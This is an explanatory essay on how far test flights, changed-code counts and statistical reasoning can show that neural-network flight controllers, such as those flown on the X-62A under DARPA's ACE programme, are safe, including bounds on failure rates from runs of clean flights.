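# Safety assurance of learned flight-control software: what test flights and code changes can show

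## What a learned flight controller is and what it means to trust one

A learned flight controller is software that flies an aircraft, or makes some of the decisions in flying it, and whose behaviour comes from training, not from rules an engineer wrote. It is usually a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers called weights to turn measurements of the aircraft and its surroundings into commands. *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), describes how four teams flew such controllers on a full-size jet in December 2022. The jet was the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. The X-62A programme reported 21 test flights and over 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software.

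The number of safe flights needed to show that the software is safe depends on the specific claim, the intended use and the other evidence. A team that wants to show that its safety pilot will take over on fewer than one flight in ten needs far fewer flights than a manufacturer that wants to show its airliner will almost never crash. Failures that nobody would accept with passengers aboard can be acceptable over an empty desert range with a pilot ready to take the stick. If a simpler trusted system can override the network, or if engineers have mathematically proved something about the network, the safety case depends less on the flights.

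Trusting a learned flight controller means having enough justification to accept its risks. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published by the US civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines safety assurance as the activities and documents that provide "sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable". The roadmap also tells engineers to treat AI as an algorithm or computer and never as a human, partly because its malfunctions differ from a person's. An examiner can pass a human pilot after a handful of flights because the examiner has long experience with other humans and can predict how someone who flies well today will probably behave in next month's bad weather. No one has comparable experience with a newly trained network, so its good record covers only the conditions in which it flew, and any claim beyond them needs a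 separate argument. Europe's regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), accounts for this limit by requiring evidence of safe and reliable performance within a declared operational domain, the stated conditions in which the software is meant to work.

### The layers of control

Several layers of software connect a tactical decision to the movement of a control surface. The lowest layer, the control laws, compares the aircraft's motion with the commanded motion many times a second and moves the surfaces to reduce the difference. An autopilot above it holds a speed, height or heading, or follows a path. The control laws and autopilot together make up the flight autonomy. The mission autonomy, which people call the AI pilot, sits above them and selects the manoeuvres and tactics.

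The April 2026 crash of a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed combat aircraft that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force, shows why the distinction matters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, a review by the company and the Air Force blamed the autopilot for miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot is part of the flight autonomy, which is separate from the mission autonomy software that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace develop for the programme. A count of lost aircraft is therefore little evidence about an AI pilot until someone has worked out which layer failed. An AI pilot's clean record also depends partly on the quality of the layers beneath it.

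Engineers can also add the top layer without rebuilding the rest. DARPA (2026) reported that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 through an added kit that left the jet's core software unchanged, and that the pilot could switch between human and AI control. In November 2026, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Shield AI's mission-autonomy software, Hivemind, had flown several uncrewed aircraft in formation, using tactics for fighting beyond visual range.

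Designers place the learned part at different levels of this stack. Some networks control the stick and throttle. In *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022), the combat network issues a throttle command and an action that an inner loop uses to compute target angles for the aircraft. A flight controller then flies to those targets. The network issues new commands only at longer intervals, because frequent changes could make the flight controller unstable. The top-level network in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (2023) sits higher still. It outputs one of four numbers, three of which specify which opponent to attack, while the fourth switches to a different low-level policy.

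Placing the learned controller high in the control stack puts more conventional software between a bad output and the control surfaces. This doesn't remove the hazard, because an autopilot will fly a stable path into a hillside if the layer above commands one.

### How training produces a controller

The network's policy is its rule for turning a situation into a command. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe one in unusual detail in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. They built it for a DARPA contest of simulated F-16 dogfights, where it came second overall and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by five wins to none.

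The simulator gave the policy the aircraft's own position, velocity, acceleration and attitude (which way it points and how fast that is changing), the angles at which the air meets it, and values such as fuel and thrust. It also gave the policy the opponent's position, velocity and attitude. Fifty times per simulated second, the policy output four numbers, one each for aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. These are the main inputs to the F-16's flight control system, so the policy replaced the pilot's control inputs and left the control laws unchanged. Other designs rely more on relative geometry. The inputs in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) include the distance to each opponent and the angles between the aircraft, all scaled to between −1 and 1.

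Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, is trial and error with a score. The network receives a state and outputs an action, the simulator computes what happens next, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. Pope and colleagues used a variant that looks for the policy π with the highest value of

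Σₜ E[ rₜ + α · H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and π(·|sₜ) is the probabilities that the policy gives to each possible action in state sₜ. H is the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and α sets how much the entropy counts. The second term keeps the policy's actions varied during training, so that training doesn't settle on the first behavior that works.

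The contest rewarded an aircraft only for holding its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was (3000 − d)/2500, which falls from 1 at 500 feet to zero at 3,000 feet. A policy early in training might never get its opponent into the cone, and so never receive a reward to learn from. The team therefore added intermediate rewards based on expert knowledge of air combat, a practice called reward shaping.

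The engineers wrote the reward, but training produced the behaviour, which matters for safety because no one wrote the rules the aircraft follows in flight. The contest's reward included nothing for flying smoothly. An aircraft that went below 1,000 feet lost, but a policy trained this way has no line of code that forbids low flight, only weights that made it rare in the simulated fights. Pope and colleagues trained three low-level policies, each with a single hidden layer of 12,288 artificial neurons, plus a selector to switch between them. An inspector could read every weight without finding a safety requirement. The FAA roadmap notes that conventional assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of the design, and that this assumption doesn't carry over easily to a learned system.

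Training also fits the policy to the simulator, including its simplifications. This simulator gave exact positions for both aircraft, with no sensor noise. DARPA reported that the teams that flew AI agents in December 2022 had no major issues but found some differences from their simulated results. Later work has moved closer to what a real aircraft can measure. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) describes 27 intercepts over eight flights in April 2026, in which the AI agents used tracking data from an infrared sensor.

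### Frozen models and the word "non-deterministic"

A learned flight controller could in principle keep learning in flight, which the FAA calls "learning AI". The FAA uses "learned AI" for software that no longer changes once it is in operation. A network of this second kind, with its weights fixed, is a frozen model. The distinction affects how much test evidence is worth. If the weights change in flight, the controller is no longer exactly the one that engineers tested. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's warning that such adaptation may degrade performance and weaken the original safety profile. With a frozen model, the designer can finish the safety work during design and validation. Engineers can still load a new version between flights, but that version is a different controller.

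Once training stops, a neural network is frozen. It is then a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions, so the same input gives the same output. People in aviation often call neural networks "non-deterministic", in contrast to conventional software, but this is usually wrong for a frozen network. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, notes in its glossary that a frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic. The FAA roadmap, in a passage reproduced in JDA Solutions' *FAA's ROADMAP for the unknowable AI future*, distinguishes "fixed and deterministic algorithms" from software that keeps learning.

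A learned controller does not always produce exactly the same output from the same input. A policy like the one Pope and colleagues trained produces probabilities for its possible actions, and if the flight software uses them to pick an action at random, it can give different commands in identical situations. Designers can avoid this by always taking the central or most probable action. Some parallel processors also add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last decimal places of the result.

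I suspect that critics who call the software "non-deterministic" are mostly worried that nobody can easily foresee what the network will output for an input that nobody has tried. That worry is fair. Repeating a test point (one planned manoeuvre or encounter within a flight) doesn't resolve it, because the wind, the fuel load and the other aircraft are never quite the same twice, so the inputs vary even though the network stays the same.

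### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion figure

In civil aviation, how rare a failure must be has long depended on what the failure would do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large transport aeroplanes, sorts "failure conditions" into five classes. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft's systems with a particular effect, such as the loss of all pitch control.

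| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or more crew work | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
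| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

The last figure comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British officials working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a target of one per ten million flight hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target by a hundred, which gave one per billion flight hours for each condition.

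The limit of one in a billion per flight hour therefore applies to each condition separately. Suppose 1,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A single condition exactly at the limit would produce 0.09 expected events over the life of the fleet, and a hundred such conditions would produce nine. The FAA states that these values are not its goals or expectations for accident rates. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, and designers have to meet that rule through backups and separation.

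A failure rate doesn't apply to software in the way it applies to a pump. Pumps wear out at rates that engineers can measure and combine. A software fault is a design error that is present from the start and produces the same wrong output whenever the triggering input arrives. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* says there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. Regulators ask for disciplined development instead. In its response to comments on a 2016 rule proposal, EASA explained that for development errors it translates "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process, for example Development Assurance Level A. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. They set how rigorous the work must be under standards such as DO-178C for software. A developer who announces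 a network "certified to one in a billion" has confused a failure rate with a level of confidence in the development process.

A failure rate can still be meaningful for a learned controller, even a deterministic one. How often the network receives inputs that it handles badly depends on where and how the aircraft flies, and test flights can estimate that frequency. The estimate applies to the network together with its operating conditions, and it goes out of date when either one changes.

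### Three kinds of permission to fly

"Cleared to fly" can mean very different things. Permission for an experimental test flight covers particular aircraft under tight conditions. It rests heavily on limiting the harm if the software fails, by using a safety pilot and a remote range and putting few people at risk. The FAA roadmap, as quoted by the news site Unmanned Airspace, describes experimental aircraft as a way to gain experience with AI without the assurance that scheduled passenger service would require.

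The armed service that owns an aircraft grants its military airworthiness approval, and can accept risks for its own missions that a civil regulator would not. This approval also comes in degrees. After the April crash, a pause of about six weeks and a software update, the Air Force cleared the YFQ-42A to resume test flights. Approval for routine service with front-line squadrons is a separate and larger decision. In a statement in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force defended accepting risk during testing instead of in operations.

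Civil type certification approves a design and every aircraft built to it. For a large transport aeroplane, the FAA expects the applicant to show that each catastrophic failure condition is not anticipated to occur during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes under that certificate. The standard varies with the kind of aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA's special rules for aircraft that take off vertically apply the one-in-a-billion rate to catastrophic failures in the "Enhanced" category.

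AI agents flew the X-62A, a military test aircraft, with a safety pilot aboard, and nobody had to show a one-in-a-billion failure rate before takeoff.

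## The X-62A programme and what its counts record

Most of the X-62A's early AI flights belonged to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA began in 2019 to develop combat software that pilots could trust. ACE used the dogfight as its test problem. Pope and colleagues explain the choice by analogy with human training, in which pilots must master basic close-combat manoeuvres before moving on to more complicated missions.

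### From the simulator to a real jet

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, the contest of simulated F-16s, in August 2020 to reduce risk before any real flights. The eight finalists' designs ranged from hand-written rules to networks that learned everything from training. In practice rounds, the finalists' programs fought each other, human pilots and agents supplied by DARPA, some of which behaved like cruise missiles. Heron Systems, a small company that Shield AI bought the following year, won the contest. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Heron's work contributed directly to ACE.

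Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, told reporters that the contest's simulations had no rules to stop an agent from exceeding the F-16's structural limits. Engineers added those rules shortly before live flights began, according to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024). Col. James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, said an agent could fly the jet only after it had shown it could routinely fly safely.

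ACE had planned to fly small-scale aircraft next, but the X-62A allowed it to skip that phase, which Hefron said saved a year or more. Engineers can program the two-seat jet to handle like other aircraft. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, described a "sandbox for autonomy" within its flight controls, where an agent sends commands as if to a simulated model of the aircraft.

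The first campaign ran from 1 to 16 December 2022 and consisted of 12 flight tests, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. ACE shared those flights with the laboratory's programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO). The AACO agents fought one-on-one engagements beyond visual range against a simulated adversary, while the ACE agents practised dogfighting against other AI agents. All of these opponents existed only in software, so the fights involved no second aircraft that the AI could hit.

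Engineers could swap one programme's software for the other's in minutes, and pilots several times completed tests for both programmes within hours of each other. The AACO team could also fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours. That speed was a selling point of the aircraft, but it also means that the "12 flight tests" covered more than one controller.

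### Which flights make up the 21

The figure of 21 flights comes from an April 2024 announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), which reported that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. The article is publicity for the team's place among the finalists for the Collier Trophy, an American aviation award, and gives none of the definitions that a test report would. According to a Defense Department update described in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, the 21 flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023. The War Zone adds that they were flown in three test windows.

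The 21 flights almost certainly include ACE's share of the 12 December flights, because the period they cover opens in December 2022, when ACE agents first flew. Adding the two counts to get 33 would therefore count some flights twice. Nobody has published the size of ACE's share, and it is unclear whether the 21 include any flights that carried only AACO agents. DARPA referred to "multiple sorties" for ACE that December, so at least two flights belong to both counts, and together the counts cover between 21 and 31 different flights.

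The accounts also differ on whether the 21 flights include those against a crewed opponent. Overt Defense reports Hefron as saying that 21 tests came before the dogfights started. The Defense Department's dates run to September 2023, the month of the first dogfight, and Kohler introduces the figure with "in total" just after mentioning the dogfights. The public record is consistent with either reading.

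### The engagements with a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first time AI algorithms had flown an F-16 against a human-piloted one in combat scenarios within visual range. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, officials said the agents had prepared by running "billions" of simulations.

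The team increased the risk in steps. The X-62A began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones and then flew high-aspect engagements, in which the two jets approach nose to nose. Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, then the school's deputy commandant, said they got as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, which is presumably their combined closing speed. At that speed the gap shrinks by 1,760 feet a second, so two jets on a collision course would have had about 1.1 seconds left. A safety pilot would have had very little time to notice and correct a bad command, so much of the protection came from the margin the team chose in advance.

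Hefron declined to say who won, citing classification. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's work on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but he did not make clear whether he meant flights or simulations. The score would be weak evidence of safety, because an agent can win a fight while breaking the rules that keep both aircraft intact.

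### What officials disclosed about takeovers

Safety pilots aboard the X-62A had an independent means of disengaging the AI. Officials made several reassuring statements about these flights, each covering something different.

| Statement | Where it appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilots did not have to activate the safety switch | Kohler | The dogfights over Edwards Air Force Base |
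| Pilots never had to take back control from the AI | Overt Defense, paraphrasing Hefron | Unclear: the dogfights alone, or all the flights |
| There were no violations of the training rules | The War Zone, quoting a speaker in the programme's video | "This test campaign", with no dates |
| The team can update agents and fly them again within hours without airworthiness or safety issues | Air Force Research Laboratory, paraphrasing an AACO official | AACO's way of working |

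Kohler's statement is the most precise but also the narrowest, because it covers only the dogfights. If Overt Defense is right that the 21 flights came before the dogfights, Kohler's statement applies to none of them. The combined claim of "21 flights without a takeover" relies on Hefron's broader remark, which is available only as a paraphrase that gives no time period.

Automatic safety trips, which monitor more than 200 limits, can also take control of the X-62A from the AI. According to The Air Current, a trip disengages the experimental controller as the aircraft approaches a limit, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. A flight could include several trips without the pilot ever touching the safety switch.

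Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, told The Air Current that during a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". He did not say whether this had happened to him with an AI agent in control. The trips date from the late 1990s, and the school has used them with many other experimental controllers. No public account gives the number of trips during the dogfights or any other flight. Hefron's remark does not necessarily rule out trips. A trip ends with a human flying, but a pilot who receives control automatically may not describe that as having had to take it back.

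The training rules are the norms of safety and conduct that human pilots follow in mock combat. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a developer's account of the same flights, describes "near-zero safety violations" as a top priority and mentions strict criteria for calling a halt, such as a minimum altitude. "Near-zero" is a goal, so it doesn't contradict the claim of no violations. But a halt called in time can prevent a violation, and neither the company nor the officials have published the number of halts.

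Trips and halts show that the protection around the agent is working, not that the aircraft has failed. They would also be the most useful numbers for judging the agent itself, because they record how often it headed somewhere it shouldn't have gone. A programme can fly 21 times without losing an aircraft or breaking a training rule and have either no trips or fifty, and the agent would look much worse with fifty.

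### What "over 100,000 lines" could mean

The 100,000 changed lines average about 4,800 per flight over 21 flights. The changes were probably uneven, since the flights fell into three windows with gaps between them, and engineers may have made large changes during the gaps and small ones from day to day. The War Zone reports that the agents were reprogrammed nearly every day during the tests.

The public sources don't identify which software the team counted. Software is generally called "flight-critical" if a fault in it could endanger the aircraft. That description would fit the agents that commanded the jet, the interface that carried their commands and much of the X-62A's own control software. The War Zone connects the changed lines with the reprogramming of the agents. Lockheed Martin (2024), which helped to integrate the software, repeated both counts without a breakdown. The total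 probably excludes the safety trips, which Gray said the team left alone. That would be reassuring, because the layer protecting the pilot would have stayed the same despite the changes to the software above it.

A count of changed lines also depends on whether programmers count a line once however often they edit it or once per edit, and on whether they include comments, deleted lines and automatically generated code. The count does not measure how much the changes affect the aircraft's behaviour, because altering a single number in a control law could make the aircraft unstable, while adding a thousand lines of logging code could have no effect on how it flies.

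Learned controllers add a further problem because retraining changes the weights, which engineers usually store in a data file rather than as lines of code. Each of the low-level policies that Pope and colleagues trained for the 2020 contest had 12,288 neurons in its hidden layer and issued four commands, so connecting that layer to the commands took at least 12,288 × 4 = 49,152 weights. If each weight were counted as a line, retraining one such policy twice would add about 98,000 line changes from that part of the network alone. If weights were excluded, the same retraining would add nothing to the count, although the aircraft might fly quite differently afterwards. Public sources do not show which convention the X-62A team used.

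The number of versions that flew is also missing. Four developers supplied agents for the ACE flights in December 2022: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Overt Defense reports that the pilots switched between AIs to compare them, so a single flight could involve more than one. If each of the 21 flights had carried one agent and the four developers had shared the flights equally, each developer would have had about five, and near-daily changes would have split these among several versions. The flight count therefore does not show how long any one version flew.

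The figure does support a claim about the test process. A team that can change flight-critical software this often, and keep flying without an accident, has a working way of containing mistakes. That is unusual in military aviation, and it was a large part of what the programme advertised.

### The flights since 2023

Tests against human pilots continued into 2024. On 2 May that year, Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A, according to Hatch and Kozaitis in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. A safety pilot sat behind him, as on every flight of the jet, and AI agents responded to a simulated threat. FlightGlobal quotes the Air Force as saying that the flight controls "remained untouched". In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that one of its agents had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres aboard the aircraft, according to Army Recognition's *U.S.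 Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*.

Until 2026, the agents fought in simplified conditions and with human help. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, listed real-world sensors, contested environments and non-cooperative adversaries among the things the X-62A did not yet include. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, a spokesman for the test wing at Edwards said that human operators locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfight tests while the AI flew the plane.

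A test programme called HAVE HEAT removed part of that help in April 2026. The X-62A carried an infrared search-and-track pod, which followed a live T-38 training jet and passed the data to an AI agent. The agent locked onto the target on its own and flew the X-62A into position to intercept it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The team had completed integration and ground testing in three months.

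The 27 intercepts are more informative than the number of flights because each was a separate encounter with a real aircraft. However, Lockheed Martin did not publish the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. Twenty-seven intercepts would be a strong result from 27 attempts but a weak one from 60.

The pilot's role in HAVE HEAT is poorly documented. Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a captioned photograph, shows the commander of a flight test squadron and the school's director of research departing on a HAVE HEAT mission on 16 April. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, states that the pilots aboard the X-62A remain responsible for the safety of its tests. Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin has published whether or how often the HAVE HEAT crews intervened.

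The school ran a parallel programme that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, to test several technologies on the X-62A. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* lists among them an autonomous agent from outside the usual large contractors and enhanced safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits that its operator sets. InternetUA names 3Laws Robotics as the supplier of the safety software. It also lists an open software platform that helps sensors recognise targets and an IBM processor that ran simulations to calculate flight paths. HAVE HOLIDAYS missions also carried a crew. The Air Force's account doesn't give the number of flights or any results for the safety rules. Adding these flights to a total of AI flights would combine tests of a controller with tests of other technology, such as the IBM processor.

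The newest flights use standard F-16s instead of the X-62A. The Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) programme fits them with the autonomy kit mentioned earlier. Flights to check the modified aircraft began in June 2026, and an AI agent took control about a month later, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026). The pilot monitors the agent from the cockpit and can take back control with a switch. DARPA plans to use the fleet to test multiple agents in scenarios with several aircraft. Its July announcement describes the pilot's switch but mentions no automatic trips like the X-62A's, so a clean VENOM flight may not have had the same protection as a clean X-62A flight.

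### What the programme set out to show

Hefron told reporters that the tests were meant to find a way to show that his team could safely test AI agents in air combat (Defense One, 2024). Gray similarly said that dogfighting was only the problem the team had to solve to start testing such software in the air.

The evidence on that aim is good. Several developers' agents flew a full-size fighter, the software changed almost daily, the jet flew against a crewed opponent, and officials reported no accident. Gray said every flight test had been "low risk", meaning each test point carried no more risk than normal F-16 flying. His rating applies to the whole arrangement, including the safety trips, the pilot and the careful build-up. He called the agents "completely unproven robots", and the arrangement had to be safe even if they behaved badly.

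Estimating a failure rate for service would require a definition of failure (for example, a forced takeover), the number of failures, and the hours or encounters flown, all for one version of the software under stated conditions. The programme has published none of this in full. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software without a failure, a failure rate as high as 13% per flight would still be consistent with the results at 95% confidence.

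Valpiani said in the programme's video that there was no civil or military pathway to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems. After Kendall's flight, Fortune (2024) reported that the Air Force was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 AI-enabled uncrewed warplanes, with the first operating by 2028. Those aircraft will have no safety pilot aboard to take control when a safeguard trips.

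## How small a failure rate a run of safe flights can show

The 13% figure for the X-62A comes from a calculation that works for any run of flights without a failure. Suppose a team counts forced takeovers as failures, and every flight has the same unknown probability p of one. The chance of no takeover is then 1 − p for a single flight and (1 − p)ⁿ for n flights. The calculation holds only if the flights are independent, resemble the flying that the claim is about, and all use the same software.

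The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 21 flights of one unchanged system, 0.05^(1/21) is about 0.867, so the bound is 13.3% per flight. For mental arithmetic, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. This approximation errs slightly on the cautious side. It gives 14.3% for 21 flights and 3% for 100 flights, where the exact bound is 2.95%.

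The 13% bound isn't an estimate of the failure rate. The true rate for a controller with 21 clean flights may be far lower, but it may still be quite high. For example, a controller that forced a takeover on one flight in 30 would complete 21 flights without a takeover about half the time.

Counting test points instead of flights doesn't lower the bound on the failure rate per flight. If each of the 21 flights held ten test points and all 210 went well, the bound would fall to 1.4% per test point. At that rate, a flight with ten test points would have a 13.3% chance of at least one failure, the same as the bound from counting flights.

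### The flights needed for a given claim

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of flights a team must complete to rule out a given failure rate at 95% confidence. The last column gives the total required if one of those flights fails.

| Failure rate to rule out, per flight | Flights needed with no failure | Flights needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
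| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

To show even that a safety pilot will take over on fewer than one flight in ten, a team needs 29 flights without a takeover, but the X-62A team reported only 21.

One failure raises the number of flights required by about 58%. The calculation then uses the chance of at most one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which shrinks more slowly as n grows than the chance of no failures. A single forced takeover in 21 flights would have raised the upper bound on the failure rate from 13% to about 21%.

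The team also has to choose its plan before it flies. Suppose it will stop at 299 flights if there are no failures, and continue to 473 if there is one. A controller with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 100 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets two chances.

Good controllers can fail these tests. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 500, five times better than a 1-in-100 target, has only a 55% chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. A team that wants a high chance of passing therefore needs a controller with a failure rate much lower than the one it is trying to prove.

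### One failure in a billion hours

If failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT), which falls to 0.05 when T ≈ 3/λ. The civil limit for one catastrophic failure condition is about one in a billion per flight hour, so showing by test flights alone that software meets it would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying continuously would need about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,000 years.

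In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument for software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They treated software failures as random events with a rate, because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, ten times stricter than the hourly figure. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

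Butler and Finelli examined two ways to shorten the testing. The first uses the record of debugging. A program usually becomes more reliable as programmers find and fix its faults, and a "reliability growth model" fits a curve to that improvement and extends it. Butler and Finelli took failure data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six fixes. If that trend continued, and the program handled ten inputs a second as a flight controller might, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

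Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in the testing of a real command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Testing first finds the faults that show up most often, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. The paper also cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

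The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and a voting device takes the majority answer. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two or more will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours, yet each version only has to be tested long enough to measure a failure rate of one in a million runs.

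This calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli calculate, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything up to about 1 in 100. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran a million test cases, and the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. One reason, Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are hard, so if one team mishandles a case, another team is more likely than average to mishandle it too. I expect the problem to be at least as serious for learned controllers that share a simulator, since each network could learn the same simplification from it.

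Testing also can't show how often two versions fail together, because joint failures are too rare to observe in a practical amount of time. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

### What to expect from the next flight

The upper bound does not give the probability that the next flight will go well, which a pilot might reasonably want to know. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian approach, which starts with a belief about the controller, called a prior, and updates it using the test results.

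The simplest choice is a uniform prior, under which every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally believable before the first flight. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next m flights all succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 21 successful flights in a row, the next flight succeeds with probability 22/23, or about 96%. The next 22 flights all succeed with probability 22/44, or one half, and the next 1,000 all succeed with probability 22/1,022, or about 2%. To raise that last probability to 95%, the team would need about 19,000 successful flights in a row.

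The 96% chance of success on the next flight is consistent with the 2% chance of 1,000 successes in a row. If the chance of success on each flight were known to be exactly 22/23, a run of 1,000 successes would be practically impossible. The 2% comes from the possibility that the controller is far more reliable than that, which the 21 flights do not rule out.

Littlewood and Strigini derive a similar rule for running time. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for a time t₀ without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t₀ without failing. The observer would therefore have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

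The uniform prior implies a 50% chance of failure on the first flight, a risk no test pilot would accept. A team with good evidence from elsewhere can start from a more favourable prior, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants to show an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000. The assessor essentially has to believe that already before the test starts.

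The same reasoning applies to software development methods. Suppose a company's method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems in ten attempts. With no prior knowledge of how often the method succeeds, the chance that the eleventh system will also be ultra-reliable is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. The remaining 1-in-12 chance that it won't be is a lot of doubt for a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

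### The replies to the 1993 papers

The arithmetic in these two papers has held up well. People have disagreed mainly about what to do with it.

Littlewood and Strigini's retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), described two opposite reactions. Some engineers they respected rejected probabilities for design faults altogether and wanted better development practices instead. Others used the 1993 argument to defend existing certification, saying regulators are right not to ask software developers to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion because nobody can. Ladkin (2005) preferred to drop claims of ultra-low dangerous failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

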